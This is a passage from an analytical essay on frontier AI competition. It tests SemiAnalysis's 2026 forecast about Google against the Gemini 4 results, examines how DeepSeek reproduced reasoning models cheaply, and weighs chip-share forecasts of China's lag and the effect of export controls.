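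By then Google no longer seemed afraid to release its models either. Albergotti (2025) reports in *Google releases highly anticipated Gemini 3* that the Gemini app had 650 million monthly users. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, told him that the model and product teams were working so closely that the products were ready when the model was.

### The 2026 forecast: departures and culture

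Nine months later SemiAnalysis reached the opposite conclusion. Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, wrote on 7 August that Google's odds of having the best model again had "dropped to zero". (GCP is Google's cloud business.)

Kan and colleagues reported that Google had announced a complete change of DeepMind's leadership two days earlier. By their account, Hassabis was no longer involved in day-to-day operations. Jeff Dean, who had co-founded Google Brain and started the TPU programme, was leaving to found a company called Discovery Loop. Oriol Vinyals, another Gemini leader, was going with him, as were the senior engineers Sanjay Ghemawat and Quoc Le. Kavukcuoglu, the only remaining Gemini co-lead, was taking over. They also wrote that Noam Shazeer, John Jumper and most of Gemini's best reinforcement-learning researchers had recently left. These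 details come from SemiAnalysis rather than from Google or a major news organisation.

The case did not rest on departures alone. Kan and colleagues also argued that:

- Google's models had become weak. They counted Gemini as eighth or ninth, and wrote that Google had quietly cancelled its next flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro.
- Google was committing large amounts of compute to Gemini's rivals on long contracts, with no way to get it back for research.
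- Google's culture was bureaucratic, slow and timid. As an example they wrote that DeepMind had a chatbot a year before ChatGPT, but was not allowed to release it because Google feared for its core business.

In a July note to clients, the firm had also said that Meta and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, would likely both pass Google in model quality by the end of 2026.

Kan and colleagues considered an objection to their own view, that the old leadership had little chance of catching up and so a new one might improve Google's odds, perhaps after Google bought a young AI company for its staff. They rejected this because they thought the problem was Google's culture, not Dean and Shazeer. They also pointed out that Google had acquired DeepMind this way.

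Logan Kilpatrick, who works on Google's AI products for developers, called the article "such a superficial take" and praised the people still working on Gemini. His reply gave SemiAnalysis's readers little to check, since an employee would likely praise colleagues whether or not the company was in trouble.

The forecast looked right for the next few weeks. Shao (2026) found in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* that on 3 September Google's best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, ranked only tenth on the Artificial Analysis index. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had just passed every Google model, and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, taunted Google about it. Google had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June but still listed it as coming soon.

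Google's decline was less steady than the article claimed, though. Kan and colleagues wrote that Google peaked with Gemini 3 Pro and that the gap to OpenAI and Anthropic had widened ever since. But The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* shows Google leading that index, one of the main rankings, again in February 2026, with 57 points to 53 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. That was less than six months before SemiAnalysis ruled out a return.

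### Gemini 4

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September 2026 and opened it to developers in mid-October. On 28 October it announced the stronger Gemini 4 Carbon, which was at first available only to selected cybersecurity specialists (Khaleej Times, *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model with cybersecurity focus*, 2026). Gemini 4 Neon followed on 18 November.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reached the top of the Artificial Analysis index 82 days after SemiAnalysis had put the odds at zero. Google DeepMind lists Carbon at 59 on version 5.0 of the index, one point above Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and two above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ETV Bharat's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Its Latest Powerful And Cybersecurity-Focused AI Model* (2026) also reports that Carbon ranked first. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* confirms that model's score of 57.

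Google's lead was short. According to the technology blog TecAdmin (2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and Carbon became generally available on 10 November. Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the same version of the index. If Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5.2 on its release day, Google led for twelve days, all before most customers could use Carbon.

Neon did not regain the lead. The blogger Willison (2026) describes a table Google published that gives Neon 61 and Carbon 60. Google was then third, four points behind Fable 5.2, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in between.

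On Arena, Google's lead has lasted longer. According to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026), Google won Polymarket's end-of-month market every time from August 2025 to January 2026, Anthropic won the next eight, and Google won again in October. Carbon was first when Arena (2026) updated its leaderboard on 18 November. Four days later Arena (2026) had Google in the top three places:

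| Rank | Model | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 1,527 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 1,520 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 1,512 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | Meta | 1,512 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 1,507 |

Carbon also led on 24 November under the betting markets' settings, which remove style control. DeFi Rate reports that it scored 1,539 under those settings, 11 points more than Argon.

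The forecast that Google would not reach the top again was therefore wrong on two of the three yardsticks within three months. A probability of zero gets the worst possible Brier score if the event happens. Kan and colleagues also used the softer phrase "basically zero", so "zero" can be read as an exaggeration, but Gemini 4 did reverse Google's decline, which they had specifically written that they did not expect.

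A simple trend model would not have supported so much confidence. In Epoch's data of 1 September, Google was between 5.2 and 6.3 ECI points behind the leader. If we treat a gap of 5.5 points as lasting, the formula for a challenger's chances gives Google an 8% chance of taking the record with a model released two months after the leader's, and 20% after three months. Those odds are low, but they apply to a single release, and Google was going to release several models.

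The gap also looked more permanent than it was. The frontier gains about seven points in six months, so a company that was level with it in February and released nothing better would be about seven points behind by the end of August. Google was no further behind than that. Being late is itself a sign of trouble, and Shao cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google discarded candidates for Gemini 3.5 Pro because they did not improve enough on the smaller Flash models. But a company can fall half a year behind because a flagship model failed and still be able to build the next one.

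The forecast about Meta and SpaceXAI runs until 31 December. Meta was ahead of Google on the Artificial Analysis index in early September, so SemiAnalysis was right about Meta for a time. By late November Google was ahead of both companies again. Meta's best model was 15 points behind Carbon on Arena, and no Grok model was in the top 15. On the Artificial Analysis index, the only models above Neon came from Anthropic and OpenAI. One strong release from Meta could still change the ranking, but SpaceXAI is further behind.

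### Owning compute and using it for research

In 2023 SemiAnalysis treated Google's chips as a measure of what Google could train. By 2026 it was instead asking who inside Google got to use them. That is a better question, because Google also uses the chips to run its search engine and chatbot, and rents them to cloud customers.

Kan and colleagues estimated that Google was selling more than 20% of all TPUs shipped from the third quarter of 2026 to the end of 2027 directly to Anthropic, on top of the chips it rents out. They thought Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, had won an internal fight over compute. They put Gemini's annualised revenue at $12 billion in the second quarter of 2026. For the end of 2027, they expected the cloud business to earn over $73 billion from other companies' AI, plus $120 billion from TPU sales. Those numbers would give a manager a strong reason to serve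 customers first.

How much this would hurt Gemini depends on whose share shrinks. A tenfold change in compute is worth at most about 20 ECI points. If Google gives up 20% of its chips and every use shrinks in proportion, research loses

20 × log10(1 / 0.8) = 1.9 points

This is less than two months of progress. But suppose that out of every 100 chips, products and existing customers already use 60 and research gets 40. If Google sells another 20 and takes all of them from research, it halves the research compute. The loss is then

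20 × log10(40 / 20) = 6.0 points

or about five months. The same sale can be a minor cost or a serious one, and outsiders who know how many chips Google sold still don't know which. (The 40 and 60 are invented for the example.)

Shao gives some evidence that compute was scarce inside Google in 2026. The company told investors that its supply was constrained, while its models were processing 22 billion tokens a minute for developers, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier. According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, Flash models need less computing capacity to modify than the larger Pro models, so several research teams can try different improvements at once.

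The Flash models were good products. On DeepSWE, which tests whether a model can turn a short request into a working change to existing software, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 each passed about 74% of runs. Flash cost $2.36 per task and Opus $11.84. A company with limited compute and many paying users could sensibly prefer such a model to a flagship, but that choice does little to raise its position in a ranking of top scores.

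The success of Gemini 4 shows that Google kept enough compute for a leading model in 2026, but the chip sales could still hurt later models. Most of the chips in SemiAnalysis's estimate were due for delivery after Google had started training Gemini 4, so the company has not yet trained a flagship with the full commitment in place. SemiAnalysis could therefore still be right about the allocation of compute, even though it was wrong about Gemini 4. However, if Google makes enough chips for itself and its customers, the sales could pay for more research.

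### When departures would show

Google had begun Gemini 4 before the August departures. Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* reports that the model was already in pre-training when Google announced its second-quarter results in July. Dean and the others who left in August had probably helped to plan it. Argon came out eight weeks after their departures were announced, and Carbon came out twelve weeks after.

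Kan and colleagues treated the departures as both a cause of future problems and evidence of current ones. Losing good researchers can make later models worse, but that takes time. The evidence could be tested sooner, because people inside a company know how its next model is doing. Kan and colleagues wrote that the departures were obviously not the actions of people excited about Gemini 4. If that inference had been right, the problems would have shown in Gemini 4. Instead Carbon reached first place, so the departures were a poor guide to the next model's quality. Senior researchers can leave a good model behind because they want to run their own company or because investors are offering them billions.

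It is still unclear whether their departure will set Google back. The first models they did not help start should appear in 2027, if development takes as long as it did for Gemini 4. Even then, it will be hard to separate the effects of their departure from those of new leadership and compute sales, because all three changes happened in the same year.

There is already one partial test. Reinforcement learning comes after pre-training, so departures from reinforcement learning teams should affect models sooner than departures from pre-training teams. Kan and colleagues wrote that most of Gemini's best reinforcement learning people had left before July. If this is true, Google did much of the late training of Gemini 4 without them. In Google's own table, Carbon scores nine points more than Argon on the Artificial Analysis index, and Google announced the two models four weeks apart. Carbon might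 be a larger model trained in parallel, so Google did not necessarily make all of that progress in a month. Still, a company that could no longer do this kind of work would be unlikely to get this result.

Investments also take time to pay off. Shao reports that Google had moved more researchers and compute to coding since the beginning of 2026. By April it had formed a special team for this, with Google co-founder Sergey Brin and Kavukcuoglu directly involved. In the summer a forecaster could see the departures and the missing flagship, but not yet the results of that work. Google's first ECI record likewise came almost two years after the merger of Google Brain and DeepMind.

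The argument from culture has a different weakness. Branwen accused Google of lacking conviction in 2020 and SemiAnalysis doubted its resolve in 2023, yet Google led on all three yardsticks in November 2025. If the culture was the same throughout, it can't explain why Google was ahead in November and behind in August. It could explain why Google leads so rarely for a company with its resources, and why both of its ECI records lasted only about three weeks. That would justify giving Google a low probability of leading in any given month, but not a zero probability in every month.

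### First place on which measure?

Google's position in 2025 and 2026 depends heavily on the yardstick. The Arena column below uses Polymarket's month-end winners, except in the last row.

| Date | Google on the Artificial Analysis index | Leader on Arena | Leader on ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of November 2025 | 1st, by 3 points | Google | Google |
| February 2026 | 1st, by 4 points | Anthropic | OpenAI |
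| Around 1 September 2026 | Best model 10th | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| End of October 2026 | 1st, by 1 point | Google | (Gemini 4 unscored) |
| Late November 2026 | 3rd, 4 points behind | Google | (Gemini 4 unscored) |

November 2025 is the only date in the table on which the three agree. The latest ECI standings are from September, before Gemini 4, so they don't show whether Google regained a general lead.

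Arena's scores also make Google's current lead look larger than it is. A lead of d points corresponds to an expected share of votes of

share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d / 400))

Carbon's 20-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 means that voters should prefer its answer about 53% of the time. OpenAI has no model in the top 15, so its best model is at least 34 points behind Carbon, but Carbon would still win only about 55% of votes against a model 34 points behind. A company can have three models at the top of Arena while users barely notice the difference.

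The ranking changes again with the type of request. Carbon is only one point above Argon in Arena's category for software and IT questions, and GPT-6 Astra does make the top 15 there. ETV Bharat reports that Carbon was fourth at launch on a separate leaderboard for building websites, after gaining 89 points. TecAdmin notes that even in Anthropic's table, Carbon beats Fable 5.2 by 53.9% to 51.4% on AutomationBench, a test of office software tasks. Artificial Analysis uses a version of that test in its index, but Fable 5.2 is ahead in the index overall.

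Artificial Analysis acknowledges in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* that its index may not apply directly to every use. This limitation matters less than it might seem for SemiAnalysis's forecast that Google had no chance of reaching the top again, because that forecast is wrong if Google reaches the top on any reasonable measure, even for twelve days. The weaker claim that Google would not be the best overall could still be defended in late November, when Anthropic and OpenAI were both ahead of Google on the broader index.

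## DeepSeek and the rapid copying of reasoning models

Google took its first ECI record in March 2025 with a reasoning model, a kind of model that OpenAI had introduced six months earlier. The Chinese company DeepSeek had already released one in January, although it had far fewer chips than Google or OpenAI. If a company can copy a major advance that quickly and with so few chips, having the most compute or being first may matter less to who leads than the earlier cases suggest.

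### What o1 introduced

OpenAI announced o1 and released an early version on 12 September 2024. The company had used reinforcement learning to train the model to work through a long "chain of thought" before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1's accuracy rose smoothly as the company used more compute for this training and as the model used more compute to think about each question. Until then, developers had relied mainly on larger pre-training runs to turn compute into capability, and o1 gave them two more ways to do so.

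On the 2024 AIME, an exam for strong American high-school mathematicians, o1 solved 74% of problems with one attempt at each. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised this to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. In OpenAI's comparisons, people preferred the early version of o1 to the older GPT-4o for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks.

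OpenAI told its rivals that the method worked but revealed little about how it worked. It showed users only a summary of the chain of thought, for reasons that included competitive advantage, user experience and the wish to monitor the model's unaltered reasoning.

### How DeepSeek reproduced it

DeepSeek's paper on its own reasoning model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes a simple procedure. DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a language model it had already trained, and gave it problems with answers that a program could check. For each problem the model wrote 16 answers. An answer earned a reward if the final result was correct and another for putting the reasoning between designated tags. The training algorithm, called GRPO, then compared each answer with the other 15:

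advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and all 16 use the right format. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the correct ones. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the problem provides no training signal about correctness, so training needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

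The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME during training. Its answers also grew longer, although DeepSeek did not reward length. They were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added several thousand examples of readable reasoning and further rounds of training to make R1, the released model.

OpenAI's decision to hide its chains of thought therefore did not prevent imitation. To train R1-Zero, DeepSeek needed only to know which final answers were correct, not how o1 reached its own. DeepSeek may still have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) mentions an analysis of characteristic phrases which suggests that DeepSeek trained on text from OpenAI's models and later on text from Gemini. Epoch is unsure how much weight to give this analysis.

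The reinforcement learning took little compute. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, or 5.3 million answers in total. Even if every answer had reached the maximum length, training would have taken about 6 × 10^22 FLOP by the standard count of operations, or 2% of the compute for V3's pre-training. This count omits some of the extra computation that long answers require, but a total several times larger would still be small compared with pre-training. A company that already had a good base model could therefore copy the method without a new pre-training run.

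R1 was close to o1 on the tests that both developers reported:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 74.4% | 79.8% |
| MATH | 60.3% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.6% | 77.3% | 71.5% |

These are results for mathematics and science questions, which suit this kind of training, and the two companies may not have used identical settings.

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train R1. It puts o1 at ten times as much, 4 × 10^25 FLOP, but calls that figure a speculative guess. Epoch assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for the later training.

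General progress in methods would explain only part of a tenfold saving in compute. Most of the compute went into the base models, which the companies released about seven months apart. If the compute needed for a given performance falls 3.5-fold to tenfold a year, it would fall two- to fourfold in seven months. The rest of the saving could come from DeepSeek's own efficiency, the narrow choice of tests, or an error in the guess about o1.

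### What the $5.6 million covered

Early reports claimed that DeepSeek had trained its model for about $6 million. That number comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and it refers to V3, the model DeepSeek had before it made R1:

2.788 million GPU hours × $2 an hour = $5.576 million

The total is what someone who already knew exactly how to build V3 would have paid to rent chips for the final run. The report explicitly excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, methods and data. The total also excludes the cost of buying and housing a cluster of 2,048 chips, because the $2 per chip-hour is an assumed rental price. It doesn't include R1's reinforcement learning either, because none of the hours in the table were spent on it.

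For that purpose, the number is believable. V3's pre-training used 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP over 2.664 million GPU hours, which works out to 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, or 34% of the 10^15 that Epoch assumes for an H100. DeepSeek's H800 chips are a version of the H100 with slower connections. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts 2.5 million GPU hours from its own scaling formulas, close to the total DeepSeek reported, and concludes that the known scaling laws still held for DeepSeek.

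DeepSeek was nonetheless efficient. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that Meta used 30.84 million GPU hours for Llama 3.1 405B, 11 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3, and got comparable or worse performance. Meta's model uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, also 11 times as many as the 37 billion that V3 uses. Most of the saving therefore seems to come from V3's "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. DeepSeek refined this design, but its basic principle was available to any rival because Google had published it in GShard by 2020.

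Some corrections of the $6 million claim overstate the cost. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts the "real cost" closer to $1.6 billion, without naming the analysis behind this. At $2 an hour, $1.6 billion would buy 800 million GPU hours, which DeepSeek's cluster would need 45 years to provide. The figure must therefore cover much more than one training run, such as a company's whole stock of hardware. Comparing it with the rental bill for V3 is as misleading as comparing that bill with OpenAI's research budget.

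### Inventing faster with a tenth of the compute

DeepSeek's example suggests that a company can partly replace chips with better methods. In April 2026, Epoch AI asked whether better methods could make up for having only a tenth of the leaders' compute. Such a gap is realistic, because Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

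The answer depends on the ratio of effective compute:

ratio = (leader's compute / challenger's compute) × (leader's efficiency / challenger's efficiency)

A method that makes both companies three times as efficient leaves a tenfold gap between them unchanged. To close the gap in three years, the challenger would have to become ten times as efficient as the leader, which means its efficiency would have to grow by a factor 2.15 times the leader's each year (2.15³ is about 10). If the leader's efficiency rose 3.5-fold a year, the challenger's would have to rise 7.5-fold. This assumes the gap in chips stays the same.

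A developer that is behind could take the lead by inventing better methods than the leader does. DeepSeek developed GRPO and a technique that reduces the memory a model needs for long texts. A shortage of chips gives researchers a strong reason to look for such savings, and trying a risky method that fails costs less on a small training run than on a large one.

Epoch nevertheless thinks that richer companies probably have an advantage in inventing new methods. Researchers need compute to test ideas, especially to check whether a method still works at a larger scale. Some methods, such as the Transformer, also save more compute on large runs. Richer companies can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for living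 costs. Epoch adds that scaling laws, modern language models and reasoning models all came from OpenAI or Google.

This historical record is weaker evidence than it seems. OpenAI out-invented Google with GPT-3 despite having less money. But it used more compute on GPT-3 than Google had yet used on any language model, so it was not short of compute in Epoch's sense. No comparable case shows a company with a tenth of its rivals' compute repeatedly inventing the most important methods.

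### Copying the leader's methods

A poorer company can also wait for a rival's discovery and reproduce it. Researchers change jobs and talk to each other, companies publish papers, and a finished product shows that an approach works. Several companies released reasoning models within months of o1, some using several times less training compute. Epoch AI has heard a rumor that Anthropic reproduced the method within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, and finds it plausible.

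Epoch's other example is RoseTTAFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Academics built it within seven months of seeing DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, when they knew only the outline of DeepMind's design. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on one measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and Epoch estimates that the academics used about half as much compute as DeepMind.

Copying saves the poorer company much of the cost of finding out what works. But it takes time, even for a company that understands the new method at once. If the next training run takes three months and the frontier rises 14 ECI points a year, the leader gains another 3.5 points before the copy is ready. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so they still have to do their own research despite other companies' discoveries.

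The richer company can copy too. DeepSeek published R1's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, along with a detailed paper. A rival with ten times the compute could take anything useful from them and apply it at a larger scale. Epoch therefore doubts that copying gives poorer companies enough relative advantage to offset a tenfold gap in compute. Its economic evidence supports this view but is only loosely comparable. One study found that a firm's market value rises by 2–3% when companies working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%.

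### Training on a stronger model's outputs

Training on text generated by a rival's model most clearly helps the poorer company, because the stronger model belongs to someone else. People usually call this distillation, though the term originally meant training a small model to match the probabilities a larger one assigns to every possible output.

DeepSeek showed how little text it can take. It used R1 to write about 800,000 examples, roughly 4 billion tokens, and trained smaller existing models on them, including several from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The training itself is cheap. For a model with 32 billion parameters, it takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, or a four-thousandth of the compute for V3. Epoch AI lists how the Qwen models then performed:

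| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model keeps most of R1's score on MATH but loses nearly two thirds of it on AIME. On GPQA, it loses almost all of R1's margin over the 25% expected from guessing among four choices. Measuring efficiency on MATH alone would therefore greatly overstate the gain. The low training cost also excludes what Alibaba had already paid to pre-train the Qwen models.

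The evidence is patchy for Epoch's guess that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of tasks. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with six times fewer training tokens, but distillation was only part of its recipe. Voters preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the smaller model is much worse on some benchmarks, especially those testing factual knowledge. Under Arena's formula, 56% is a gap of 42 points, which was more than enough to drop a model from first place to outside the top 15 in November 2026.

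Rivals appear to have used the method on a large scale. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. If each averaged 10,000 tokens, that would be 100 billion tokens, or 25 times as much text as DeepSeek used to distil R1.

The leading companies can limit distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger one, by restricting access to their best models. A poorer company still needs its own reinforcement learning to develop reasoning across many kinds of tasks, and distillation mainly helps it catch up with the stronger model. Epoch thinks distillation probably makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but doesn't close it.

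Epoch concludes that compute is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier, except when there is a breakthrough as large as reasoning, which gave a roughly tenfold saving in pre-training. If only a company with a tenth of the leader's compute had such a method, the two would have about the same effective compute until the leader copied it. With reasoning, the company with more compute had the method first. DeepSeek's success therefore shows that a company with less compute can follow a breakthrough quickly, but not that it can use one to take the lead.

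### Simultaneous discovery and copying

There is an old argument that it hardly matters who makes a discovery first. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, recalls that in 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of some 150 discoveries and inventions that several people had made independently. On this view, once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are working on a problem, somebody will solve it. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes a stronger claim from a 1961 paper by Merton, that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiple and that only those made once need a special explanation.

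Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) apply this argument to AI in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses, and cite the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell's and Elisha Gray's lawyers filed papers on the same day in 1876. Their AI example is GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that the compute to train such a model became available only around 2020. Their company, Mechanize, aims to automate all jobs, so they have an interest in presenting automation as inevitable.

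Two years is a short delay in the history of technology, but GPT-4 led ECI for half that time. The example would fit Barnett and colleagues' argument equally well if Google had trained the model in 2021 or Anthropic in 2023. They could therefore be right about which technologies appear in a given decade without being able to say who will lead next year.

Merton himself attached a condition that matters when only a few companies can afford to look for a discovery. Historians know who succeeded, he pointed out, but usually not how many others tried and failed. If the number of people working on a problem falls far enough, its solution may become "anything but inevitable" for some time. Suppose each laboratory working on a problem has a 20% chance of solving it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is

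probability = 1 − (1 − 0.2)^n

for n laboratories, or 89% with ten of them, 49% with three and 20% with one. Merton also thought that a genius does the work of a considerable number of less talented scientists. Others would eventually make the same discoveries, but it would take many of them.

Every company that released a reasoning model after September 2024 had OpenAI's announcement of o1 to learn from, whereas Gray did not need Bell's telephone to know that one was possible. The announcement showed that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked, that more compute kept improving the results, and what scores to expect. These companies could therefore commit researchers and chips without the risk OpenAI had taken.

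To show that o1 was inevitable in late 2024, one would need evidence that other developers were about to build something similar without knowing about o1. There is some evidence of this, since DeepSeek had published GRPO early in 2024, months before o1, and had used it to train models on mathematics. If Anthropic really reproduced the method in two weeks, it probably already had most of the necessary pieces. But a method can also be easy to copy because the hard part was knowing that it was worth trying, and copying it in two weeks is consistent with both explanations.

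The copying shows that a lead from a new method may be short. After o1, OpenAI stayed ahead on ECI for about six months, at one point by a wide margin. Without OpenAI, the industry could have taken a few months or more than a year to develop reasoning models. The fast copying doesn't put an upper limit on that time, because it happened after OpenAI's announcement.

Other critics of Mechanize's essay object to its claim that people can't steer technology. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, rejects total determinism and argues that societies can develop some technologies ahead of others. Kulveit argues that a better-coordinated civilisation could choose its path through the possible inventions. They may be right, but choosing a direction for the whole industry would require far more cooperation than one company needs to be six months early.

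### A forecast based on chips

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects China to stay three to six months behind the United States through 2028. *Why America Wins* bases this forecast mainly on chips. The group estimates that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips as of 2024 and China 15%, and it expects these shares to stay about the same through 2027.

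A training run can use only the chips that one developer controls, so the lag between countries can be shorter than a fivefold national advantage in compute would suggest. AI Futures Project estimates that Google has about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. In its scenario, China starts concentrating its chips in 2026 and gives a single national project 10% of the world's compute, while the leading American company has 15–20%, only 1.5 to 2 times as much.

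The earlier calculation of how long better methods take to make up for having half the compute also works for other gaps, so it can be used to check the forecast lag. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a developer with the same methods but r times less compute lags by 12 × ln(r) / ln(g) months.

| Leader's share against China's project | r | g = 3.5 | g = 6 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
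| 15% against 10% | 1.5 | 4 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| 20% against 10% | 2 | 7 months | 5 months | 4 months |
| 20% against 5% | 4 | 13 months | 9 months | 7 months |
| 10% against 1% | 10 | 22 months | 15 months | 12 months |

The top two rows are close to the forecast of three to six months. The bottom row shows why the assumption of a national project matters. With China's chips divided among many companies, each would be at least a year behind even with better methods.

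The group rejected the objection that China has more researchers, arguing that methods leak between companies, America attracts talent from everywhere, and researchers without compute can't test their ideas. In its model of research automation, even a thousandfold larger pool of excellent researchers speeds up progress only 25-fold. It concludes that a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times would hardly matter. That doesn't clearly follow, because if the relationship is a power law, four times the talent would still nearly double the speed. The argument about leaks is stronger, since leaks limit how much either country can gain from its own discoveries.

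### How export controls enter the trend

A forecast based on chip shares partly depends on predicting government decisions. In 2022, the United States began to stop the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from selling advanced chips to China. *Why America Wins* estimates that the controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, even though loopholes and smuggling have weakened them. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

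A stricter policy could halve the Chinese project's compute, from 10% to 5%, which would add four to seven months to its lag (third row of the table). Doubling the compute would shorten the lag by the same amount, possibly to zero. A single enforcement decision could therefore change the forecast by as much as the entire predicted lag, though the effect would be delayed because companies keep the chips they already have. The AI Futures Project believes that DeepSeek succeeded partly because it had bought many chips just before the restrictions took effect.

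Export controls matter even more over longer periods. AI Futures Project thinks that if enforcement stays mediocre, China could make large numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s, and the American lead could shrink to almost nothing by 2030. Strict controls that also cover manufacturing equipment could delay China's independence in chipmaking until the late 2030s. The agency that enforces the rules has a budget of about $200 million, less than many companies spend on a single data center, so a small political decision could have a large effect on the trend.

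### How far behind are Chinese and open models?

In April 2026 Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models had stayed roughly the same distance behind the frontier on ECI. It suggested this was because the gap in compute had not changed much either, though it had too little data on total compute to show this. In its September data, Moonshot and Alibaba were both 5.2 to 6.3 points behind Anthropic's Fable 5 as of 1 September. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later.

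| How to measure the Chinese lag | Months |
|---|---|
| Points behind Fable 5 on 1 September, at 14 points a year | 4.5–5.4 |
| Time from Fable 5's release until China matches it, at the same rate | 7–8 |
| Points behind GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, at 14 points a year | 8–9 |

Only the top row falls within the forecast of three to six months. It is also the measure most favourable to China, because Fable 5 was already almost three months old. The bottom row is unfavourable to China because it measures the lag just after an American release. The middle row is a projection that assumes Chinese models keep improving at the frontier's pace. A reasonable summary is a lag of about seven months, slightly longer than the AI Futures Project expected. New Chinese models could have shortened it since September.

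The forecast was close partly for the wrong reason. It assumed China would begin combining its chips in one national project, but Moonshot and Alibaba are competing companies. If each has about a tenth of the leaders' compute, the table of compute shares implies a lag of 12 to 22 months. They may have had more compute than that, or copying and distillation may have made them several times more efficient, which is consistent with Epoch's analysis.

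National chip totals also hide large differences between companies. On 1 September, Google and xAI scored in the same range as Moonshot and Alibaba, even though Google had far more chips than the Chinese companies. America's lead over China came from two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI.

Epoch thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow in the next two or three years, because American companies are building data centers with millions of chips while export controls limit Chinese companies' access to chips. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, has said that the gap may be widening. Smuggled chips and rented cloud capacity could slow any widening, and China's own chip production matters more in longer-range forecasts.

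Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the frontier by a similarly steady margin. Many come from Chinese companies, and Moonshot has usually published its weights, so its lag of about seven months is also a rough guide for open models. But the open-weight lag can change without any company becoming more or less capable. Alibaba, for example, keeps its best models closed, so open models understate what their developers can build. Baidu became more open after R1, releasing the weights of its ERNIE 4.5 model and citing DeepSeek as a reason. If a leading company published the weights of its best model, the open-weight lag would fall to zero, a change that could not have been predicted from trends in compute.

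## xAI and Meta: what money and hiring bought

DeepSeek got close to the frontier with few chips. xAI and Meta, by contrast, could afford almost any hardware on the market, and Meta could also outbid its rivals for researchers. Yet neither had led ECI by September 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the top three models at that time all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The cost of a training run

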